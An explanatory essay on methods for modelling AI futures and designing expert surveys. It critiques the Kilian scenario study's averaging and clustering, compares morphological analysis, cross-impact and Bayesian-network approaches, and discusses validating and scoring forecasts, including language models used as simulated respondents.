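*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) explains the method with a small model of how well Swedish rescue services are prepared for accidents with hazardous materials. The model has five dimensions, such as the level of planning and the level of training. Four of them have four conditions and one has three, so choosing one condition from each gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 768 combinations.

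If there are *N* dimensions and dimension *i* has *vᵢ* conditions, there are *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*_N combinations, but only Σ *vᵢvⱼ* pairs of conditions, summed over the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs of dimensions. The number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of combinations, so the method uses pairs.

| | Rescue services model | Kilian framework |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 5 | 14 |
| Pairs of dimensions | 10 | 91 |
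| Pairs of conditions from different dimensions | 144 | 981 |
| Full combinations | 768 | 15,116,544 |

The next step is the cross-consistency assessment. A group of specialists, led by a facilitator with no stake in the outcome, takes two dimensions at a time and asks whether they constrain each other directly. If they do, the group checks every pair of conditions to see whether the two can coexist. The group in Ritchey's example decided that a rescue service can't have a full preparedness plan if its staff have only basic training, so it marked that pair with an X. A dash means that two conditions fit well, and a K means that they are possible together but unlikely or problematic.

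Marking a pair of conditions with an X eliminates every combination that contains the pair. A few hundred judgements can therefore narrow down 100,000 combinations, which are too many to read one by one.

Some pairs contradict each other logically. In a model of Sweden's bomb shelter programme, "only largest cities" was incompatible with giving everyone the same quality of shelter. Other pairs conflict with what people know about the world, such as pairing earthquakes with a strategy of prevention. Others are possible but undesirable. The fire chiefs, for example, thought it bad policy to hand out expensive equipment without the training to use it. Ritchey wants the group to record which kind of objection it has, so that nobody mistakes a value judgement for a fact.

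Usually between 1% and 10% of the combinations remain, and *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) gives a similar range. More remain in models of the distant future, because it is hard to rule anything out with confidence. Even 1% of the Kilian combinations would be about 151,000, so an analyst would still need a way to choose among them.

The assessment also tests the definitions. Ritchey calls it a "garbage detector" because the first attempt usually shows that some concepts are too vague and need rewriting. Every condition must also be compatible with at least one condition in every other dimension, or the group has to add an option such as "not relevant". Kilian's misuse condition would have failed this test because it contradicts all three technical safety conditions. Without a fourth technical safety option, the assessment would have eliminated all 5,038,848 combinations that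 include misuse.

The European think tank CFG used morphological analysis for its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* in 2024 and 2025. It chose nine yes-or-no parameters, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It then ruled out pairs and triplets of values that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, it excluded an escalating AI rivalry between the US and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not see enough at stake. The four exclusions that CFG explains would by themselves leave 210 combinations. CFG used judgement to sort the remaining combinations into about ten groups.

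CFG published its reasons for excluding combinations, so readers can check them. For example, it says it left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models anyone can download) do not lead to large-scale misuse. But the pair it lists as excluded is open-weight models with *inadequate* guardrails, which looks like the opposite.

### What the Kilian model adds

In *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian planned to rank the consistency of each pair and referred readers to Ritchey for details. The published paper includes a cross-consistency step, but its only example of a pair to remove is a condition paired with itself. Lack of time may have been one reason, since Kilian said that such a project was hard to do in six months.

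Kilian and colleagues scored each pair of conditions by averaging the two likelihood scores from their survey and, separately, the two impact scores. They did not ask whether the two conditions can coexist.

It is unclear how the paper counts "scenario pairs". It uses the term for full combinations of one condition from each dimension, and reports 15,116,544 of them. That figure matches four dimensions with four conditions and ten with three (4⁴ × 3¹⁰), which makes 46 conditions, not 47. The paper also uses the term for two conditions taken together, and reports 1,120 of these after removing redundant and inconsistent ones. But 46 conditions form only 981 pairs across dimensions, or 1,035 if pairs within dimensions are included, and 47 conditions would form only 1,081 in total. If the model counts every pair twice, 1,120 would mean 560 different pairs, but the paper does not explain why the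 other 421 of the 981 are missing.

The next step groups the pairs with an algorithm called *k-means*, which treats each pair as a point on a chart of likelihood against impact. The algorithm starts with one centre per group, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and Kilian and colleagues chose four. They matched the conditions to these groups and wrote a story for each group.

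In *Balancing Act*, countries turn inward, AI stays weak and advanced AI is more than 40 years away. In *Accelerating Change*, Western technology giants gain power at the expense of governments as AI advances over 20 to 40 years. *Shadow Intelligent Networks* covers the same period, but advanced abilities arise from many AI systems interacting across networks. In *Emergence*, a secretive programme in Asia produces a fast takeoff within 20 years, during an arms race.

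K-means groups pairs of conditions that have similar scores, so a group can contain pairs that don't belong to the same future. On the paper's scale from 0 to 1, a fast takeoff combined with AI that stays about as capable as it was in 2022 scores 0.645 for impact and 0.36 for likelihood. A lone inventor combined with centralised diffusion scores 0.655 and 0.345. The algorithm would almost certainly put these two pairs in one group, although the conditions in the first pair contradict each other.

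### Why an average cannot stand for a combination

The paper's own example pairs the AGI condition, in which AI becomes as capable as humans in every domain, with a moderate competitive takeoff. Their likelihoods are 0.51 and 0.55, and the model's likelihood for the pair is 0.53.

Suppose for a moment that these scores were probabilities. Two things can't happen together more often than the rarer of them happens at all, so the joint probability is at most 0.51. It also has a minimum. Since 0.51 and 0.55 add up to 1.06, the two conditions must overlap by at least 0.06. In general, for probabilities *a* and *b*,

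max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ *P*(both) ≤ min(*a*, *b*).

If the two conditions were independent, the joint probability would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 0.28. The model's 0.53 is above the highest possible value, which is 0.51, the smaller of the two probabilities.

Any other pair would have the same problem, because the average of two scores is never lower than the smaller one. The lowest likelihood in the survey is 0.27, so no pair can score less than 0.27, even if the two conditions could never occur together.

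Averaging gives wrong results even if, as Kilian and colleagues could fairly answer, the ratings look more like plausibility than probability and so don't have to follow the laws of probability. Low capability scores 0.36 with a fast takeoff and 0.30 with a slow one. The impossible future is rated more plausible than the obvious one because fast takeoff had the higher score on its own.

Longer scenarios make this worse. An extra condition can never make a scenario more likely, but adding "developed in the US or Western Europe", which has a likelihood of 0.78, raises the average of any scenario that scores below 0.78. Forecasters made much the same mistake when they rated an invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break as more likely than the break alone.

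### Do the groups survive another rule?

Kilian's defence is that the scores only sort futures into broad groups. If so, it should not matter much whether the model averages the likelihoods or combines them another way.

Multiplying them is the obvious alternative. If *m* is the average of two likelihoods and *d* is half the difference between them, their product is

*ab* = *m*² − *d*².

Multiplication therefore ranks pairs much as averaging does, but it ranks a pair lower when its two values are far apart. The pair with the largest gap in the model is low capability (0.27) with development in the US or Western Europe (0.78), which has an average of 0.525 and a product of 0.21. AGI with today's machine-learning methods has a lower average, 0.505, but a higher product, 0.255. Since no gap is larger than the first pair's, multiplication can reverse the order of two pairs only if their averages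 are within about 0.07 of each other. Pairs near the border between two groups might change groups, but most pairs would not.

The four futures are a better test because they are what readers remember. The table classifies them on six dimensions that can mostly be determined from the paper's descriptions: capability, takeoff, diffusion, timeframe, race dynamics and region. For example, *Shadow Intelligent Networks* is classified as a moderate takeoff with multipolar diffusion.

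| Future | Average likelihood | Lowest likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| Accelerating Change | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.073 |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.078 |
| Emergence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.013 |

All three rules rank *Accelerating Change* and *Shadow Intelligent Networks* well above the other two. *Emergence* has the highest average impact on these dimensions, at 0.78, while the rest score about 0.5 or less. So the defence holds up reasonably well on the choice of formula.

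Kilian and colleagues conclude that *Emergence* is less likely than the other three futures, but *Balancing Act* scores lower under every rule in the table. The averages are close, so including the other eight dimensions might reverse the order.

The bigger weakness is that every rule in the table starts from the same ratings of individual conditions. If those ratings are treated as probabilities, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.38 for *Emergence* and from 0 to 0.55 for *Accelerating Change*. *Emergence* could be the more likely of the two if a fast takeoff would almost guarantee centralised control and a short timeframe, but respondents were not asked whether it would.

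### What the correlations measure

Kilian and colleagues looked for connections between conditions in the correlations between scores. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two series of numbers rise and fall together. The highest they report is 0.994, between the dominant risk class and the technical safety risk. They suggest that a strong correlation between two conditions could mean that a change in one, such as a compute overhang, would influence the other, such as AGI.

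The paper explains that it averaged the conditions within each dimension, but not which series of numbers it then compared to get a correlation of 0.994. If each series had one number per respondent, a person's average rating for one dimension would predict their average for the other almost perfectly, which is hard to believe of ratings made in seconds. If each series had only two numbers, the dimension's average impact and average likelihood, every correlation would be exactly 1 or −1, not 0.994.

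Kilian and colleagues drew the conditions as a network, linking those that were strongly correlated, and ran an algorithm to look for tightly connected groups. It found two such groups, or "communities". One includes fast takeoff, the arms race and weak governance, and the other includes cooperation, strong governance and a timeframe of over 40 years.

The published averages show the same split. Among the conditions that also appear in the results table, all 16 in the first community score higher for impact than for likelihood, and all 17 in the second score higher for likelihood. Four conditions connect the two groups in the network: system failures, goal alignment, inner alignment and a timeframe of 20 to 40 years. For each of these, the impact and likelihood scores differ by at most 0.07.

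The calculation probably mixed impact and likelihood scores in the same series. That seems a more likely explanation for the four connecting conditions than how central these risks are to AI safety, which is why Kilian and colleagues find the conditions intuitive. If the scores were mixed, the communities show which conditions respondents considered more harmful than likely, but not which ones they expected to occur together.

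Even a proper correlation across respondents would not show that one condition causes another, because it describes how respondents differ from one another. Suppose half the respondents are worried people who rate both an arms race and a fast takeoff at 80, and the other half rate both at 40. The correlation is 1, though every respondent may believe that arms races have no effect on takeoff. If instead everyone believes that an arms race doubles the chance of a fast takeoff, and all give the same ratings, there is no variation to correlate. If the likelihood and impact ratings came from the two anonymous short forms, researchers also cannot correlate them within respondents, because they cannot match each person's answers across the forms.

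### Asking about the relations directly

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other industries, classifies the Kilian study as a cross-impact analysis. In that method, experts estimate how likely each event is on its own and then how likely it is if any one of the other events occurs. The Kilian survey asked only for the first kind of estimate.

A single conditional question can determine the chance that two conditions occur together. If the scores for an arms race (0.67) and a fast takeoff (0.45) were probabilities, the chance of both could be anything from 0.12 to 0.45. If a respondent also put the chance of a fast takeoff at 50% given an arms race, the chance of both would be about 0.34 (0.67 × 0.5). Asking the reverse question tests whether the answers are consistent, since the same respondent should give an arms race about a 74% chance if there is a fast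 takeoff.

The review found theoretical arguments for the accuracy of cross-impact analysis but no empirical studies of it. It also warns that the analysis can take months and that the usual simulations concentrate on the most likely scenarios, so they may neglect catastrophes.

*Cross-impact balance* replaces the probabilities with scores for influence. Weimer-Jehle introduced it in 2006 and later examined its mathematics in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009). *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) describes the procedure used to study Germany's energy transition with an AI-simulated panel. The panel scores how strongly each condition promotes or hinders each condition in every other dimension, from −3 to +3. To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that each condition receives from the rest of the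 scenario. The scenario is consistent if, in every dimension, no alternative would receive a higher total than the chosen condition.

For example, suppose an arms race scores +2 for fast takeoff and −2 for slow takeoff, while strong governance scores −1 for fast and +1 for slow. In a scenario with both conditions, fast takeoff totals +1 and slow takeoff −1, so combining them with a slow takeoff is inconsistent. The analyst must then apply the same test to the arms race and strong governance, which may well make each other less likely.

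Cross-impact balance can handle influence in both directions, but it doesn't produce probabilities. Ross and Ross also caution that a scenario can pass the test without making a coherent story. Their 15 dimensions with three conditions each required 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores. They note that the time and money needed for real panels limit how many dimensions a small project can include.

### A Bayesian network for cyberattacks

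A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it, with conditional probabilities attached. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such networks for different kinds of cyberattack. For the network on a ransomware attack against a small business, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

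The experts estimated each attack step's chance of success, assuming that the previous step had succeeded and that the attackers had AI of a given ability. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. For example, if the estimates for three steps were 80%, 50% and 50%, the attack would have a 20% chance of success. Averaging them, as in the Kilian model, would give 60%.

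Each expert had to make 50 estimates, because the model has ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the success of each step, and the experts considered five levels of AI ability. Every estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence, so each expert gave 200 numbers. The experts also gave reasons, discussed them in a workshop and then estimated again. Murray and colleagues say such a process takes weeks or months.

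Some experts still answered carelessly when the questions were more careful. One apparently ignored the baseline without AI and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

Their network is also simpler than a model of AI futures could be. They assume that an attack fails if any step fails, so each step needs to be conditioned only on the one before. Those probabilities are enough to calculate the overall chance of success, but not to answer every other question, such as how likely one step is to succeed given that some other step does. AI futures don't follow such a sequence. An arms race might speed up takeoff, and a rapid takeoff might intensify the race, but a Bayesian network can't contain loops, so the analyst would have to leave out one direction of influence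 or divide the future into periods.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They value these networks for making dependencies explicit and letting analysts update estimates as new evidence arrives. They also note that large networks are hard to compute and need many probabilities, and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated ones.

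### How many questions each method needs

The table applies each method to Kilian's 14 dimensions and 46 conditions. It leaves out impact, which would add at least 46 ratings to any method.

| Method | What each respondent judges | Number of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Kilian survey | How likely each condition is | 46 |
| Cross-consistency assessment | Whether two conditions can coexist | Up to 981 |
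| Cross-impact balance | How strongly each condition promotes or hinders another | Up to 1,962 |
| Cross-impact analysis | How likely each condition is, alone and given each condition in another dimension | Up to 2,008 |
| Bayesian network, one dimension influencing all others | Conditional probabilities | 92 |
| Bayesian network, two dimensions influencing all others | Conditional probabilities | 260 |

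Each influencing dimension in the two networks has three conditions, and in the larger network one influencing dimension also influences the other. The smaller network needs 92 numbers, the same as the number of ratings Kilian requested, but only because its designer has decided that 13 of the 14 dimensions have no direct influence on anything. Adding a second influencing dimension nearly triples the total. The questions are also harder because respondents have to imagine a particular world before they estimate anything.

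At Kilian's pace of six to seven seconds per rating, 981 pairs would take about an hour and three-quarters, and few volunteers would finish. But no respondent has to rate them all. A small team could first review the 91 pairs of dimensions and keep those with a direct connection, as Ritchey recommends. If 30 pairs of dimensions remained, they would contain roughly 320 pairs of conditions. If 79 respondents each rated 30 of these, chosen at random, each pair would get about seven ratings on average.

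Respondents would not have the discussion that exposes badly worded conditions in Ritchey's workshops, so the team should first test the pairs in conversation with a few people. Seven ratings are too few for a precise average but enough to reveal a clear contradiction. If six of seven people mark low capability and a fast takeoff as impossible together, the analyst can delete the pair, which removes 944,784 combinations.

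## Testing whether the answers can be trusted

A designer can check for mistakes before a survey opens, while people are answering it, and after the dates in the questions have passed. Most of these checks show only whether people understood the questions and answered them consistently. Scoring compares answers with what happened, but it works only for questions that events can settle.

### Interviews and pilots

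The easiest check is to watch a few people fill in the form while they think aloud. Saeri and colleagues did this with six experts from AI research, policy and industry before their Delphi study of AI risks. The testing prompted the higher threshold for catastrophic financial loss. Testers also found it artificial to rank risks beyond the first few, and the final survey asked experts to pick up to three top concerns instead. They understood "pragmatic mitigations" as the team intended, to mean realistic near-term measures.

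Six people can still miss a lot. If a problem trips up a share *p* of respondents, the chance that at least one of *n* testers runs into it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With six testers, the chance that at least one has a given problem is 91% if it affects one person in three, but only 47% if it affects one in ten. Questions for specialists are even harder to test. In the Delphi study, experts struggled to rate harm to AI systems, but only 48 of the 272 had listed AI welfare as an area they knew. Six testers with the same mix of expertise would have included about one such person.

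Interviews are also poor at finding framing effects, since a tester who sees only one wording may find it clear. Split-sample tests are the right way to find them.

A pilot of the finished form with about 20 people catches more practical problems. The designer can see how long people take, where they stop and which answers nobody uses. A pilot might have shown Kilian that 92 ratings in ten minutes was optimistic, or that the questions about impact put people off.

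### Changing the form while it is open

Kilian made many of the revisions in public. The 13 dimensions and 43 conditions in an earlier call for participants became 14 dimensions and 47 conditions in *AI Alternative Futures*. Kilian also added fuller definitions, changed some wording and phrased the items as questions.

The change may explain why the paper refers to 47 conditions but lists 46. One new dimension with three conditions would have raised the total from 43 to 46, so 47 could be an addition error. Alternatively, Kilian may have added four conditions and later dropped one.

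In a comment under the call, Kilian described the survey, a first attempt, as "rather ambiguous" and mentioned receiving a great deal of feedback. The instructions in the call were to ignore or skip any question that seemed oddly worded, but a "this question is unclear" option would have shown which definitions to fix.

Fixing a bad question partway through a survey helps later respondents, but researchers then have to decide what to do with the earlier answers. AI Impacts faced a similar choice over the 2019 survey by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, who had reworded many of its questions and changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes much of the 2019 data as "not directly comparable" with the 2016 and 2022 results, especially because framing effects can be so large.

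The same caution applies to the Kilian survey. Answers to a condition whose wording stayed the same can reasonably be averaged together, though the new items around it may have influenced them. Answers to a reworded condition should be kept separate until someone has compared them with answers to the original wording.

The unchanged conditions can help with that comparison. Suppose 30 people answered an early version and 49 a later one. If the later group rates the unchanged conditions 5 points higher on average, it is probably just more generous with its ratings. If it rates a reworded fast takeoff 12 points higher, the new wording might account for about 7 of those points. But with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of a difference between groups of this size is about 6, so those 7 points could easily be chance, and the designer couldn't tell whether the wording mattered.

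All of this requires recording each answer with the number of the version it came from. A version number doesn't identify anyone, so an anonymous form can include one.

### Checking answers against one another

After a survey, researchers can check whether each person's answers are consistent. One team did this unusually thoroughly in a 2026 survey on AI's economic effects. The 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public forecast measures such as economic growth in 2030 and 2050, giving an overall forecast and one each for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The researchers flagged seven kinds of answer.

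| Check | What triggered it |
|---|---|
| Weighted average | The overall forecast differs from the probability-weighted average of the three scenario forecasts by more than five times its own size |
| Range | The overall forecast lies outside the range of the three scenario forecasts |
| Order | The forecasts do not rise or fall steadily from slow to rapid progress |
| Direction | AI progress pushes the outcome the opposite way from what more than 85% of participants expect |
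| Time | AI progress pushes the outcome one way in 2030 and the other way in 2050 |
| Size | The forecast is outside set limits, such as annual growth below −2% or above 30% |
| Total | Unemployment and the shares of three kinds of job add up to more than 100% |

The range check works because the researchers used median forecasts and the three scenarios cover every possibility. Each scenario has at least a 50% chance of a result no higher than the highest scenario median, so the overall chance of such a result is also at least 50%. The overall median therefore can't be higher than the highest scenario median, and by the same argument it can't be lower than the lowest.

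As printed, the weighted-average check is so loose that it would catch little except typing errors. Someone who expects 60% of adults to be in the labour force would fail it only if their scenario forecasts averaged below −240% or above 360%.

The researchers emailed the flagged economists, AI experts and superforecasters, explained the checks and invited them to revise their answers. They said nobody had to change an answer that reflected a real belief, and offered $50 to people who spent substantial time on the review. They did not contact members of the public. Afterwards they dropped only the answers that still failed the range check.

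The results hardly changed. Economists' median forecast for growth in 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and their overall forecast stayed at 2.5%. The largest changes in the growth medians, half a percentage point each, were in superforecasters' and the public's forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress.

However, the filter reduced the public sample from 401 to 261 for growth and to 226 for labour force participation. More than a third of the public had therefore given contradictory growth forecasts for at least one of the two years. The filter removed far fewer experts, but that isn't a fair comparison, because the experts had been given a chance to correct their answers.

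Coherence checks cannot detect a forecast that is consistent but wrong. The checks on order, direction and time can also flag a reasonable minority view. For example, an economist might believe that moderate AI progress would create more jobs than either slow or rapid progress. An email pointing out that this view is unusual could persuade the economist to abandon a considered opinion, even if the email says no change is necessary.

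The same survey also tested respondents' knowledge with five multiple-choice questions that had known answers, such as how long a software task AI could complete more than half the time in August 2025 (a few hours). A quiz like this usefully supplements Kilian's measure of self-rated expertise, though knowing what AI can do today doesn't guarantee good judgement about 2050.

Kilian could not have used most of these checks, because plausibility ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. But a survey can still repeat one condition near the end. If many people change their rating of fast takeoff from "unlikely" to "likely" within ten minutes, their ratings are mostly noise. The survey can also include nested conditions, since advanced AI within 20 years can't be more plausible than advanced AI within 40.

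### Three rounds of a Delphi study

In a Delphi study, people can also correct their answers after seeing what others think. Saeri and colleagues held three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all of them. Between rounds, experts received histograms of the ratings, one another's comments without names, and summaries, at least some of them written by AI. The team pre-filled each person's earlier answers to save time, which also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

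Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate each risk under two scenarios, one in which governments and organisations carry on as they are and one in which they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The experts' average severity ratings were between 0.36 and 0.53 points lower with those efforts, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their estimated chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and their estimate for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%. The paper does not report how far the ratings moved from round to round.

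Severity ratings fell for all 24 risks when the scenario included precautions, so the experts noticed the difference. But each expert rated both scenarios and could see which rating ought to be lower. The size of the drop would be more convincing if each half of the panel had rated only one scenario.

Ratings may converge over the rounds for several reasons. Some people may learn that they misread a definition, or meet an argument they hadn't considered. Others may see that they are far from the peak of the histogram and move their rating towards it. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with a famous colleague, but people can still feel pressure to agree with the majority.

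The group can also converge without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 80 experts put a risk at 10% and 20 put it at 50%, for an average of 18%. If 10 of the more worried experts drop out, the average falls to 14.4% and the panel looks more united. Comparing only the answers of experts who completed every round avoids this problem.

The designer could distinguish learning from conformity by splitting the panel into random groups and showing each group only its own members' answers and comments. If all the groups end up with similar answers, they have probably responded to something they share, such as a clearer reading of the question. If each group settles near its own starting average, its members have probably followed one another. Agreement between the groups wouldn't prove that the panel was right, because every group could have found the same bad argument persuasive.

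People can also conform to an earlier survey's results. The 2026 economic survey asked how likely each LEAP scenario was to be a future panel's most common choice, the wording titotal had suggested. But it gave LEAP's preliminary averages alongside the question, including 47.9% for moderate progress. Answers close to LEAP's would therefore be weak evidence that the two groups had reached the same view independently.

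### Scoring old forecasts

Researchers usually score probabilities with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

(1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²,

where *pᵢ* is the probability given to event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Levermore (2023) scored 32 narrow milestones from the 2016 AI Impacts survey, such as folding laundry and writing good Python code, as of February 2023. The forecasts are the median answers for five and a half years after the survey.

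| Probability given | Milestones | Met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Levermore estimates that the experts expected about nine milestones to be reached, and ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have worsened to about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Levermore concludes that they did a fairly good job.

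The experts predicted the overall pace of progress well, but their score is weaker evidence that they knew *which* milestones would come first. Nine out of 32 is 28%, and someone who gave every milestone a 28% chance would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. The experts were probably somewhat better than this suggests, because Levermore rounded their forecasts down, treating anything from 10% to 49% as 10%.

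The score also depends on who decides what counts as met. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't easily tell what a lab could do, so Levermore counted only public achievements and allowed an extra year. Some verdicts are debatable. For example, writing a high-school essay that would get high marks counted as unmet, months after the release of ChatGPT.

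Levermore thought the true number of milestones met could be anywhere from 7 to 15. Each additional success among those scored at 10% would add 0.025 to the Brier score, so five more would raise it to about 0.34, slightly worse than the 0.33 expected from random numbers. Settling the outcomes is therefore the laborious part of scoring, and a survey designer can make it much easier by writing the rules in advance.

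Levermore could score only the half of respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities. The others had given probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and none of those dates had arrived. The ten-year date passed in 2026, so a researcher can now score answers in both forms. Several of the 2023 verdicts would also be different today.

### What people got wrong about 2025

The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most respondents found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts by AI Digest, which ran it. The group expected fast progress, and half thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030.

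| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
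| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were good for most of the benchmarks and much worse for revenue and public opinion. A group that expected faster progress than almost anyone else still underestimated revenue by nearly half. The question may have contributed, because its starting figure of $4.7 billion used an old number for OpenAI, and the right figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

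This matters for a survey like Kilian's, which asks mostly about consequences. Someone with an excellent record of predicting benchmark results may have little idea how governments or voters will react to those results. A one-year record is also weak evidence of long-run accuracy. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, so their scores don't show which group is right about 2030.

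Sometimes a forecast can't be scored because the measure it depends on is dropped. Respondents gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for the risk of AI persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so nobody could score the answer.

### Giving vague conditions something to observe

A condition such as "jumps in capability that society can hardly manage" cannot be scored even without such a change, because no agreed test shows whether it came true. Kilian planned to address this by developing indicators, observable signs that the world is moving towards a given condition. *AI Alternative Futures* mentions 129 of them but describes them as tentative and still to be developed. That works out to exactly three for each of the 43 conditions in the earlier version.

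The 2026 economic survey contains a good model for asking about progress in robotics in specific terms. It asked for the probability that a household robot able to do at least four of five chores would be on sale by the end of 2030. The robot would have to do them as well as the median person and succeed in more than 99% of attempts. A panel would still decide the outcome, but these criteria would leave much less room for disagreement.

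For each indicator, respondents need to state how likely it is if the condition holds and if it doesn't. Suppose a respondent gives an unmanageable takeoff a 40% chance. The indicator is that at least two major governments declare an emergency because of AI before 2035, and the respondent gives this an 80% chance if the takeoff is unmanageable and a 20% chance if it isn't. The respondent's forecast for the indicator should then be 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20%, or 44%, which researchers can score in 2035. If the emergencies happen, the respondent should raise the probability of an unmanageable takeoff to (0.4 × 80%) / 44%, or about 73%.

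The indicator measures the condition only indirectly. Governments might declare an emergency over something minor or fail to declare one during a real crisis. Two or three indicators that could fail for different reasons would be safer than one. Writing 129 indicators would be a large project, so a designer could begin with the few conditions that most affect the model.

### Language models as respondents

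Language models can answer a survey in seconds, which makes long surveys practical. For their study of Germany's energy transition, Ross and Ross used one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to rate 981 pairs of conditions. The model played five experts in areas such as policy, technology and public attitudes. Ross and Ross instructed the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, then to record one joint answer for each item.

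That panel chose 15 factors and scored their influence on one another. A computer then generated 10,000 possible paths to 2050. A second simulated panel of ten stakeholders, such as unions and consumers, chose one of four shortlisted paths, and a third panel of three experts translated that path into numbers such as carbon prices. In the chosen path, policy tightens late and emissions reach net zero with little hydrogen.

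Ross and Ross expect the method to take days instead of months. They kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words so that others can check every step, but they did not compare the panel's judgements with those of human experts. Readers can see the model's arguments in the transcripts, but they can't tell from them whether an energy economist would accept those arguments.

Five characters played by one model are also not five opinions. If *n* answers have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, they carry about as much information as

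*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. With five experts and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. Instructions to disagree may make the conversation livelier without adding any knowledge.

Using many different models helps less than one might hope. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings.

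| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23 points |

Part of the difference in spread arises because each model's five answers were averaged, whereas each researcher answered once. Kauk's reliability figures suggest that single answers from the models would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points, still far below 23.

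Kauk concludes that the answers are not independent judgements and probably echo the models' training data. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of the explanations. AI Impacts had published a median of 10% for its question about losing control of AI, so models repeating that figure could produce a similar result.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to capability, so this may mean that more capable models rate the danger higher. They may also just have learned more of what people have written about it.

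Designers can still use models to test wording. A designer could give models Kilian's four takeoff definitions and a description of AI speeding up its own development over six months, then ask which definition fits. If some models choose "moderate" and others "fast", or if they respond that neither fits, the definitions probably need work. Models can also check for gaps between time bands or contradictions between conditions, and a person can verify what they find.

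Predicting how people will react to a wording is harder. A designer could ask models both versions of the extinction question and check whether their answers reproduce the gap of about three points between the human averages, but the published results may be in the models' training data. An unpublished split-sample experiment would be a fairer test. Until models pass such tests, the fact that a change of wording doesn't affect their answers is no reason to expect that it won't affect people's.

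Simulated answers can be seriously misleading as evidence of what experts think, because they look so much like the missing data. A designer today could supplement Kilian's 42 sets of impact ratings with 37 sets from language models. If the people's ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points and the models' had one of 5, with the same average, the combined standard deviation would be about 19. The experts would appear to agree more than they do, and readers couldn't tell why from the published average.
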